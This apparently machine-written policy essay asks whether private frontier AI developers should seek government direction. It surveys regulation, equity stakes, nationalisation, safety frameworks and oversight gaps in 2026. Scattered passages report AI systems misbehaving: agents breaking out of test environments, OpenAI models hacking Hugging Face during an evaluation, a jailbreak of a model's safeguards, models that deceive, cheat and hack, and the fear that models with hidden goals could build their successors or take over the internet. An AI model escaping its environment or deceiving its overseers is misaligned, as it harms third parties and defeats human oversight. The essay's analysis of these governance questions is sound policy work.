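# Whether private frontier AI developers should seek government direction of their work

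## What it means for a developer to ask for government direction

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. A handful of them decide what the most powerful systems can do and who may use them, and each must choose whether to ask a government to direct its work. Government direction means public authority over what a developer may build, how fast, with what safeguards or for whom. It ranges from binding rules to government ownership. In 2026, the heads of several frontier developers asked for binding limits on their own work.

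At the end of 2026 the American frontier developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Executives from all five attended a White House meeting in September, along with Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. Chinese developers are close behind. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3 at frontier level by the start of August, and anyone can download its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

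Much of the debate depends on whether these companies currently answer to anyone. A developer effectively governs itself when no outside body has both the power and the information to make or overrule its most consequential decisions. It still governs itself if an agency sees every test result but cannot stop a release, or can stop a release but has no way of knowing when it should.

### Degrees of direction

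The lightest arrangement is information sharing, which barely counts as direction when it is voluntary. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026, which rejects any licensing scheme and sets up a voluntary 30-day pathway for developers to give the federal government access to a model before release, for classified testing. Officials learn what the model can do but gain no right to stop it. President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, made sharing mandatory by requiring developers of powerful models to hand over safety-test results and details of their large computing clusters.

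Mandatory audits and standards add a duty to meet certain requirements and let an outsider check compliance. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed a law of this type with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with almost the same access to a developer's systems and staff as an employee. The law would also set speed limits to keep developers short of full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors with little human involvement. The fifth element is pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development, without stopping it, so that safeguards and oversight can keep up. The speed limits and pacing go well beyond an audit because they would govern how fast a company may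 advance even when it has met the audit requirements.

A government may also hold the power to block a release or a training run. Washington delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June 2026, as Tom's Hardware reported, and restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 the same month. Power over training is broader than power over release, because a developer can use a model internally without selling it. According to Axios, an internal version of OpenAI's Astra produced advances on ten major open problems in mathematics while Astra was still unreleased. A ban on release would therefore leave most of the risk of recursive self-improvement in place. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call for an "Off Switch" that would also cover training, with the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development on demand.

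Contracts and procurement give a government influence over a developer that wants to keep it as a customer. Anthropic had supplied its model Claude to the US military on the condition that nobody use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War objected. The newsletter writer jhallard recounts in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that in February 2026 the department threatened to change Anthropic's terms of service using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law giving the president powers over private industry for national defence. The department then designated the company a supply chain risk. It remains unclear how the act could have applied. The episode shows that a government can press a developer to loosen safeguards as well as to tighten them, and can do so without an AI statute.

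An equity stake makes the state a part-owner. OpenAI has floated giving the US government 5% of the company, in talks that Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described as very preliminary, and it hopes other developers will do the same. The government already holds 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel, but it acquired those shares under the CHIPS Act, and a deal with AI developers would probably need a new act of Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders' bill of June 2026 would put 50% of the voting shares of US AI companies into a public fund, which his office valued at $7 trillion. Half the votes would bring something near control, while 5% would mostly bring a share of the profits. A 5% stake might even weaken oversight, since officials deciding whether to hold back a model would be deciding about the government's own investment. A government can also gain influence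 through a board seat, which it can obtain without buying a majority of the shares.

A public project is frontier development that one or more governments lead or own, with private developers either absorbed into it or under contract. Proposals vary in how much they would leave to the companies. In September 2024 the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator urged the US government to build its own AI industry, from chips to applications, alongside the private one. Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, found the report full of hyperbole and complained that such reports often describe an industry six months out of date. Barnett and Scher consider a much more drastic version, in which the US government races to build advanced AI and uses it to take unilateral control of AI development worldwide.

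Nationalisation, the transfer of a company's ownership to the state, is the strongest form of government direction. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues that if the two companies fail financially, the government should turn them into national laboratories under democratic control. Its starting premise is that frontier models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, when newer ones appear, which leaves developers little time to earn the money back.

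These degrees do not follow a strict order. A government that owned 5% of OpenAI would have less say over a release than one that owned no shares but could block it. The Cairo Review similarly argues that the events of 2026 show a contest over authority and no longer over ownership. It expects American control to grow in stages, starting with visibility through reporting and evaluations, then conditional permission for some training runs and deployments, then operational integration, with classified work and government claims on computing capacity. Outright nationalisation would become a serious option only if these measures disappointed the government, or after a crisis.

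The middle of this range is usually called soft nationalisation, in which the state gradually gains control through contracts, security rules, export controls and equity stakes while the company stays private. According to the Cairo Review, this has already begun in the United States. In China, the government can steer AI companies through model registration, procurement, the allocation of computing power and informal guidance, so it has little need to seize them. It also has a reason not to, since a nationalised laboratory might lose its best researchers.

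### Lobbying, submitting and handing over

People who say that a developer is "asking for regulation" may have any of three acts in mind, and the acts have different costs.

A developer can lobby for a law that binds every developer. Amodei did so in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and OpenAI published its own plan for a federal framework that month, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The company gives up little until the law passes, and from then on its competitors carry the same burden. This appeals to a company that would like to be more careful but fears losing ground. It also makes the request by itself weak evidence of sincerity.

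A developer can also submit voluntarily to officials' wishes. In late September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Such a pact can take effect without waiting for a legislature. But it binds only the companies that sign, for as long as they choose to honour it, and courts cannot enforce it. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, which would make it binding on all developers.

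Cooperation described as voluntary may not be entirely so. Several AI executives reportedly believe that the government now expects early access to their new models and continuous consultation around major launches, regardless of what the June order says. A company that meets such expectations accepts direction on terms that no legislature has debated and that officials can change from one launch to the next.

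Handing over control means giving the state the power to decide, by transferring ownership, joining a public project or granting a veto that the company cannot take back. Reversibility matters most here because a company can campaign to amend a law or withdraw from a pact, but it has no further say once it has given up its voting shares or its laboratory. OpenAI's 5% would fall well short of handing over control.

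A developer that slows down on its own keeps every decision for itself, so it is not asking for government direction in any of the three senses. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman* that Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared in September that his company would slow AI development without waiting for Congress, which is self-restraint of this kind. Amodei's November essay separates self-restraint from government direction, setting out a proposed law for all developers under one heading and Anthropic's voluntary steps under another.

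A company can do several of these things at once while refusing others. During 2026 Anthropic lobbied for binding law and adopted some of its own proposals unilaterally, after resisting the Department of War over the terms of a contract. These positions are consistent because wanting a legislature to set rules for an industry does not commit a company to doing what a particular department asks.

### Whether to direct and whether to ask

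Whether a developer should ask for government direction is a question about what one company should do, and the answer depends on what difference asking would make. This is separate from the public policy question of whether government should direct frontier AI, so a person can answer yes to one and no to the other.

Dave Karpf comes close to supporting government direction while opposing a company's request for it, at least when the company attaches its own plan. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) calls an unencumbered race among a few companies a recipe for the worst outcomes and says regulation can change what the market rewards. But he wants the public to stop entrusting Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, with so much power, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing everybody down. The underlying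 worry is regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it regulates, often by raising costs that smaller rivals cannot bear. An offer to submit to the government can raise the same suspicion. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the 5% proposal looked like a political move to win favour with the administration.

Someone may also think government direction is unwise on the whole and still advise a developer to ask for it, because they expect it to come anyway. The Cairo Review predicts that control will grow less through legislation than through improvised responses to one crisis after another. If that is right, a company that stays silent will still get direction, but of a less predictable kind, and it would do better to ask early for published rules. This argument doesn't assume that officials are wise, but it does assume that the forecast is correct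 and that the company's request will influence which rules emerge.

### What proponents expect from direction

Proponents most often name safety as their aim. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wants mandatory tests for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

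Some proponents care as much about legitimacy, the idea that decisions affecting everyone should come from institutions that everyone helps choose. Altman wrote that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules". In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, made the same case, linking democratic institutions to accountability and public trust. A developer could accept this argument even if it trusted its own judgement on safety more than the government's.

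The third aim is to end racing between developers. A rule that applies to all competitors removes the competitive disadvantage of being careful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warns that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a petition asking Washington to create international tools for slowing development if AI begins to advance beyond human control.

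Direction might also protect against theft. Anyone who steals a model's weights can use the model without the developer's safeguards. Proponents expect a state to guard weights better than a company can, or at least to make companies guard them. Finally, direction might let the public share in the benefits of AI, which is the declared purpose of the public stakes. Sanders's office calculated that the fund could pay every American $1,000 a year.

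These aims can conflict. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt, rated the risks of several possible futures. They rated a US national project low on misuse, because it could centralise safeguards and keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, but high on loss of control, war and the lasting entrenchment of a bad regime. They rated light regulation of private companies high on loss of control and misuse, and moderate on the other two. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but if they are roughly right, the same government action could secure the weights and make the race more dangerous.

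### The main positions

Four answers to the developer's question dominate the debate. Amodei and others would ask for binding law because they think only a rule covering every frontier developer can make caution viable for any of them. Advocates of a public project think the work is too consequential for private owners and want developers to hand it over or do it under contract. A third group would keep government out because they expect state power over AI to do more harm than the companies would. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, spoke for part of this group when he warned against nationalisation and, as Ma (2026) reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, attacked the plan for public shareholdings. Others would have developers submit to independent verification bodies. These are non-governmental organisations, authorised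 and overseen by government, that check whether developers meet publicly set goals. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed something similar in July 2026, an industry-funded, federally overseen standards body.

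## Whether frontier developers in effect govern themselves

Most of these answers start from the claim that frontier developers currently in effect govern themselves. The argument is that some decisions about frontier systems have large effects on people outside the company. No outside body has both the authority and the information to make those decisions, so the developers make them alone. The first premise is hard to dispute. The second was close to true in April 2026 and has since become less true, though unevenly.

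### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The usual example is Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. In the system card, a document describing the model's tests and risks, Anthropic reported that the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Zero-day vulnerabilities are flaws that the software's makers have not yet discovered. Such a model can help a program's owner repair the program or help an attacker break into it.

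By June, the organisations with access had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Both figures are Anthropic's own, and it has reasons to talk up its product. Officials still took the danger seriously. Within days of the announcement, senior federal financial officials held a special meeting with the heads of major US banks, according to *After Mythos*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

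Anthropic decided for itself what to do with the model. Before letting staff use an early version widely, it held a 24-hour internal review, its first, to check that the model would not damage the company's systems. Staff began using it on February 24. After seeing the model's cybersecurity capabilities, the company chose to release it only to a small number of partners for defensive work, under the name Project Glasswing. Outside testers, including some from government organisations, had examined the model, so officials knew about it. But Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* argues that no regulator could have required the restriction and no government could have stopped a general release. Anthropic's own rules did not require the restriction either. A footnote in the system card states that the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary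 framework for catastrophic risks.

The launch partners were mostly large American technology firms, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* also mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and a commitment of up to $100 million in usage credits. In June, after several weeks of work with its partners and the US government, the company extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. It looked for organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attacked, and required each to meet its security standards before getting access.

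These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic both wrote and applied them, and an organisation it passed over had no outside body to appeal to. The choice also involved foreign policy. A government whose banks or hospitals were not on the list had to wait while others patched their systems, and it had never agreed to let an American company set the order.

Three critics of Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos all treated the restriction as the company's own decision, but they disagreed about what was missing. Just Security wanted a legal power to pause deployments, and noted reports that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos within weeks. ARI called Anthropic's restraint responsible but saw little that would compel the next developer to copy it. It wanted independent scrutiny before deployment, based on a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system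 is acceptably safe for a particular use. Aviation and energy companies have long had to make such arguments. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) accepted that a temporary restriction may have been right, but warned that gated releases concentrate power in a few companies and agencies while software owners go without help to patch their systems. It also cited an estimate that open models trail the frontier by only six to nine months. If so, restriction delays open access to similar capabilities by less than a year.

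### What changed in June

The US government soon showed that it could stop Anthropic, contrary to Just Security's claim that no government could have. On June 9 the company released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with extra safeguards. Three days later, according to the Stimson Center, Amazon alerted senior White House officials to a way around those safeguards (a jailbreak). The White House placed both models under export controls covering all foreign nationals, and Anthropic took them offline because it could not easily comply otherwise. It later restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations with the government's approval, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

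The US government therefore has authority over releases when it is willing to use export-control law, but it used that authority after the release and on a tip from another company. An export directive also settles little beyond who may have access, so it is a poor way to decide what safeguards a model needs or whether its developer should train the next one.

Officials have even less control over what happens inside a company. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls this internal deployment and found that its governance appeared to be absent. Stix and colleagues expect developers to have growing reasons to keep their best models in-house, since automating AI research would help the leading developer extend its lead. They mainly fear that a model with hidden goals could end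 up working on its own successors, and that a company could accumulate great power without anyone outside noticing. In most of the more than 20 legal texts they reviewed, "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release, so those texts might apply to internal use too. But officials could apply them only if they knew that the model existed.

### The cryptography disclosure

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies say they promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They do not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public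 and do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

The government had a real part in this. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that on December 2 the National Security Agency called for encryption upgrades to speed up immediately, citing private disclosures from AI companies. The coordination was poor at first. Anthropic had announced a different, theoretical attack on post-quantum standards the same week, and on the day of the agency's warning a separate official statement said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was.

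Still, the government knew about the weaknesses because two private companies had chosen to look for such flaws and report them. Officials could advise on disclosure only after that. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said it was critical that the companies act responsibly, as they had promised to do in the voluntary White House accord.

Anthropic had handled earlier findings differently. In July it published two attacks that its researchers had found using Mythos Preview, one on a digital signature scheme called HAWK and one on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) notes that neither affected any system in use. Publishing harmless results and holding back dangerous ones is defensible. But the company that finds a weakness is the first to judge whether it is dangerous, and officials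 can correct that judgement only if the company involves them.

### Safety frameworks and who may change them

Developers make written commitments in safety frameworks, which typically set capability thresholds and describe the safeguards a model needs once it crosses one. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies had followed by early 2026.

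At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards under the company's *Preparedness Framework*. Leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. *Path to Astra* explains that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI wrote the threshold, decided that Astra had reached it, and chose the safeguards for release.

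OpenAI was revising the framework at the time. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power, so a company that rewrites its rules under pressure does not always make them less burdensome for itself. ARI gives a less reassuring example, in which OpenAI rated an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as "high" risk for cybersecurity and then released it, allegedly without some safeguards that critics thought the rating required. The framework was ambiguous about whether those safeguards were required, and nobody outside the company could settle the question.

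At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to help hold it to its public mission. Under this procedure, the company issued five versions between February and July 2026, and its policy page still listed the July version as current in December (Anthropic 2026). Some revisions added checks. In April, for example, the trust gained the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

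The Responsible Scaling Officer also decides what the policy means, which matters when someone alleges a breach. *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the company published its risk discussion too late, because launch partners had been using the model well before April 7. Whether this was a breach depends on what counts as a public deployment, which Anthropic decides under the policy.

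### The dropped pause commitment

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, adopted on February 24, dropped that commitment.

Anthropic's main reason for the change was a collective action problem. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported. In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three more reasons. It said that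 its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no single company could provide some of the safeguards it had planned for more capable models. For the last reason, it cited a report by the research institute RAND, which judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible".

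Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if competitors were not matching them. They add that the policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would trigger heavy costs or a pause. They disliked the change at first but came to accept it, partly because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and partly because they prefer candour to a promise the company would not keep. They still think Anthropic will be "grading its own homework".

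Some conditional commitments remain. Anthropic says it will delay a highly capable model as needed if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all of them can make strong arguments that their own models are safe. Anthropic itself would judge whether either condition holds. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic had given up a duty to pause in February, so this pause was voluntary and the company can end it when it chooses.

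### Models that left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during an evaluation. OpenAI admitted the following month that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the breach, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI's test of its own models had harmed another company, and OpenAI largely decided how to respond. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* set out plans to secure its research environments, monitor its models' reasoning more widely and do more alignment research. Anthropic has also disclosed that its agents got out of test environments and into other systems.

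No regulator is known to have penalised OpenAI or Anthropic by early December. Reuters (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, said on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. It is uncertain whether EU law applies to such tests. The Next Web (2026), in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, reported that some lawyers think a research exemption covers them.

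### What outsiders can compel

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, disclose what their frontier models can do and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own published framework. This gives a self-written document some legal force, but that force is limited because the companies keep separate documents for legal compliance. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian and European requirements, and keeps it separate from its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic has a similar compliance document alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, so dropping the pause commitment probably raised no issue under SB 53.

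California cannot halt a deployment or require particular safeguards, and New York won't be able to either when its RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, as Just Security explains. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and allowed the attorney general to sue over catastrophic harm.

The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to document the models' capabilities and reduce systemic risks. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026). This comes closest to the combination of authority and information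 that is missing according to the second premise. But the act does not specify how far a company must reduce a risk, and Just Security concluded in April that developers therefore still chose how far to reduce risks. The Commission can now challenge that choice, but it cannot keep a model off the American market, and it is unsettled how far its powers extend to research and internal use.

Courts can make a developer pay damages and hand over internal documents, and sometimes they can order it to stop what it is doing. They usually act after someone has suffered harm and can show who caused it. A company may be more careful because it expects to be sued, but a court will rarely rule in time on whether the company should release a model next week.

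Investors can withhold money, and with enough votes they can replace a board, but they have less reason to care about harm to people who own no shares. *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (Axios, 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic trying to convince Wall Street that they are growing fast while assuring governments that their models are safe. Investors do not always push for speed. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news of its November pause. But one day's trading is weak evidence, and a share price can also rise because investors think the company has developed something very powerful.

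Cloud providers supply developers with computing power and resell their models, so they could in principle cut a developer off. They also see more than most outsiders do, and Amazon's warning about Fable 5 led to the most forceful government action described here. But cloud providers have no duty to use their leverage for the public, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Anthropic's models. Google also builds frontier models itself.

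Customers can complain or leave, and sometimes that works quickly. At first, Fable 5 gave weaker answers to requests that looked like distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs), without any notice to the user. Researchers objected, and two days after the release Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. The researchers could object because they had access to the model, which outsiders never have when a model stays inside the company.

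### Where the description fits

"Self-governing" is most accurate for the decisions a developer makes before anyone outside the company has the model. These include what to train, how fast to go, how much of the research to delegate to AI and how much risk to accept internally. American officials have little independent information about these decisions and no settled authority over them. The term also fits the choice of who gets early access, at least as Anthropic made it in April. When a developer discovers something dangerous, the term fits its decision to report the discovery better than it fits the steps that follow, since officials helped shape the December disclosure.

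The claim that frontier developers govern themselves is much less accurate for general release than it was in April, because the US government has shown that it can force a model offline and the European Commission can now keep one out of Europe. The claim is already wrong for basic disclosure, which California law requires.

Competition can limit even a developer that answers to no outside body. Anthropic says it dropped its pause commitment because of what its competitors might do. If that is right, a frontier developer can be legally free to set its own pace and still be unable to slow down much without falling behind.

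## The case for asking for binding law

The obvious request for a developer in that position is a rule that slows its competitors as well as itself. Frontier developers have asked governments for rules since 2023. They agree that no company should decide the pace of AI alone, but they disagree about who should set the limits and whether those limits should cover training or only release.

### From licensing to transparency

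In May 2023, Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that licenses AI development above a certain level of capability and can revoke the licence of a developer that breaks safety standards. Amodei testified that July in favour of testing and auditing powerful models. Altman and his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever also called for the public to set the limits and goals of superintelligent systems democratically, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. They warned against applying similar standards to much weaker technology.

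Congress passed no licensing law, and for a while Anthropic asked for something milder. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, and the Collingridge dilemma, that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Anthropic therefore backed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, which would at least produce evidence for stricter rules later. By June 2026, Amodei thought Mythos Preview had provided that evidence.

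### The proposals of 2026

Amodei modelled his June plan on the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for the four risks on his list, which includes automated AI research because it could speed up the other three. The testers could be officials, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block a release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk. Amodei wanted to limit this power to the four risks and protect it against political favouritism. He added that harsher rules might become necessary if the most powerful systems came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

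In its federal blueprint, published the same month, OpenAI agreed with Amodei on testing but not on what should follow a bad result. It wanted Congress to make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) permanent and increase its funding. CAISI is a federal body that already evaluates models by agreement with developers. Once it had enough expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI would then recommend safeguards but could not approve or block the release. The developer would make that decision and publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed its statutory deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Under the FAA's system, by contrast, an airliner cannot fly without a certificate, however long the agency takes.

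The agency Altman described to the Senate could have revoked a licence, so on this point OpenAI asked for less in 2026 than its chief executive had endorsed three years earlier. The company reasoned that a new institution should build expertise and credibility before taking on more responsibility. Other parts of the blueprint would bind developers, including yearly independent audits, security requirements for model weights and protection for whistleblowers. Assessors certified by CAISI would also examine internal deployments and progress towards recursive self-improvement.

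In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned than those, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. His plan had three steps: embedding evaluators at every frontier developer, setting shared standards and limits on the rate of progress among developers in democratic countries, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He noted that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. Even a voluntary agreement can depend on the state, because competitors who agree to slow down may violate antitrust law.

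Amodei also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because developers would have had little to do with the extra time. The models of that year were too weak to deceive, cheat or hack in ways worth studying. Current models do all of these things, and he believes that an extra year or two of alignment research on them, before models reach critical capabilities, could greatly reduce the danger.

Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed the September essay within hours, according to Parekh (2026) in the investor newsletter *AI*. Huang dissented, and Washington called the idea a hoax. Those who backed the essay did not necessarily agree on one design. Hassabis had already proposed his industry-funded standards body, and frontier employees had petitioned Washington in July to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one.

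Amodei's November essay outlines a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. A developer would have to assess a frontier model's risks whenever training or internal use began, because an unreleased model can also misbehave or be stolen. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and the government could block an internal training run as well as a release. Parekh (2026) notes in the second part of his commentary that Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions. Embedded evaluators would work much as bank examiners do.

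The speed limit on self-improvement would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, as Nolan reported. For pacing in general, Amodei considered two methods. One would cap the computing power that developers use for AI research, and the other would stop them from training or deploying models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. He prefers thresholds because they reward a developer for making its models safer, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). A cap would slow careful and careless developers alike. Amodei suggested that a new law could let the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence decide when a pause was warranted.

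Parekh describes the combination of testing and thresholds as close to a licence to train, and considers it the most far-reaching idea in the essay. An agency could stop a training run even if the model posed no imminent risk. After three years, the debate had returned to something like the licence debated in 2023, but now Anthropic was asking for it.

OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours after Amodei's essay. Its two principles are evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and a requirement that developers show their safeguards are sufficient before moving past each capability threshold. According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), the limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grew and as people's own capabilities improved. The proposed metric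 is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

This is stricter than Amodei's plan in one respect. His thresholds would let a developer continue once its safeguards had caught up, while Altman and Brockman think that even a perfectly aligned system could be "beyond our control" if it were vastly beyond human understanding. But they do not say who would enforce the limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes the limit as something for AI labs to agree on, and Parekh found no government role, waiting period or enforcement in the text. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, read OpenAI's two principles as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. His reading is too harsh on the principles themselves, but it fairly describes what would happen if one developer ignored them.

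| Proposal | Who would decide | Can anyone block a release? | Can anyone block training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | Government, using official or authorised testers | Yes | No |
| OpenAI, June | The developer, after a federal evaluation | No | No |
| Amodei, November | A government agency, using official or licensed testers | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, November | Developers, by shared agreement | No enforcer named | No enforcer named |

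The difference over training matters most for recursive self-improvement, which a power over release alone would leave largely untouched.

### Legitimacy

The developers give several reasons for wanting a law, and each supports a different kind of law. One reason is legitimacy. OpenAI wrote that representative government should make choices about the pace of AI, rather than any one lab, company or special interest group. People who bear a serious risk have a claim to some say over it, even if the company imposing it has excellent judgement. A developer cannot meet that claim by hiring better safety researchers or setting up a trust to watch its board.

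The argument from legitimacy concerns who decides, so it applies equally to decisions the developer dislikes, though developers seldom mention this. If Congress held proper hearings and then voted for faster development with fewer safeguards, a developer that relied on legitimacy would have a reason to accept the result. A developer that would obey only an order to slow down values democracy as a means to safety.

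OpenAI's June blueprint is also hard to reconcile with the argument from legitimacy. It says that democratic governments must determine the rules, but it leaves each release decision to the company. OpenAI could answer that Congress would have chosen this arrangement, and legislatures do often leave decisions to private firms. Even so, the public would have decided only that developers must consider an evaluation before making their own decision about release.

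### What the state knows and can do

The state also has information and powers that companies lack. OpenAI lists classified intelligence, expertise in defence against cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, secure computing facilities and the ability to coordinate with allies. To judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, for example, a tester needs to know which steps are hard, and much of that knowledge is secret. A state can also demand documents, punish false answers and give competitors legal permission to cooperate.

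On recursive self-improvement, though, the companies have most of the information. OpenAI acknowledges in its blueprint that policymakers have no reliable way to measure progress towards it. The best outside estimate came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic had invited it in, and it reviewed internal data and interviewed staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). METR's researchers thought that help from AI explained much of the change. A regulator would have needed similar access to know this.

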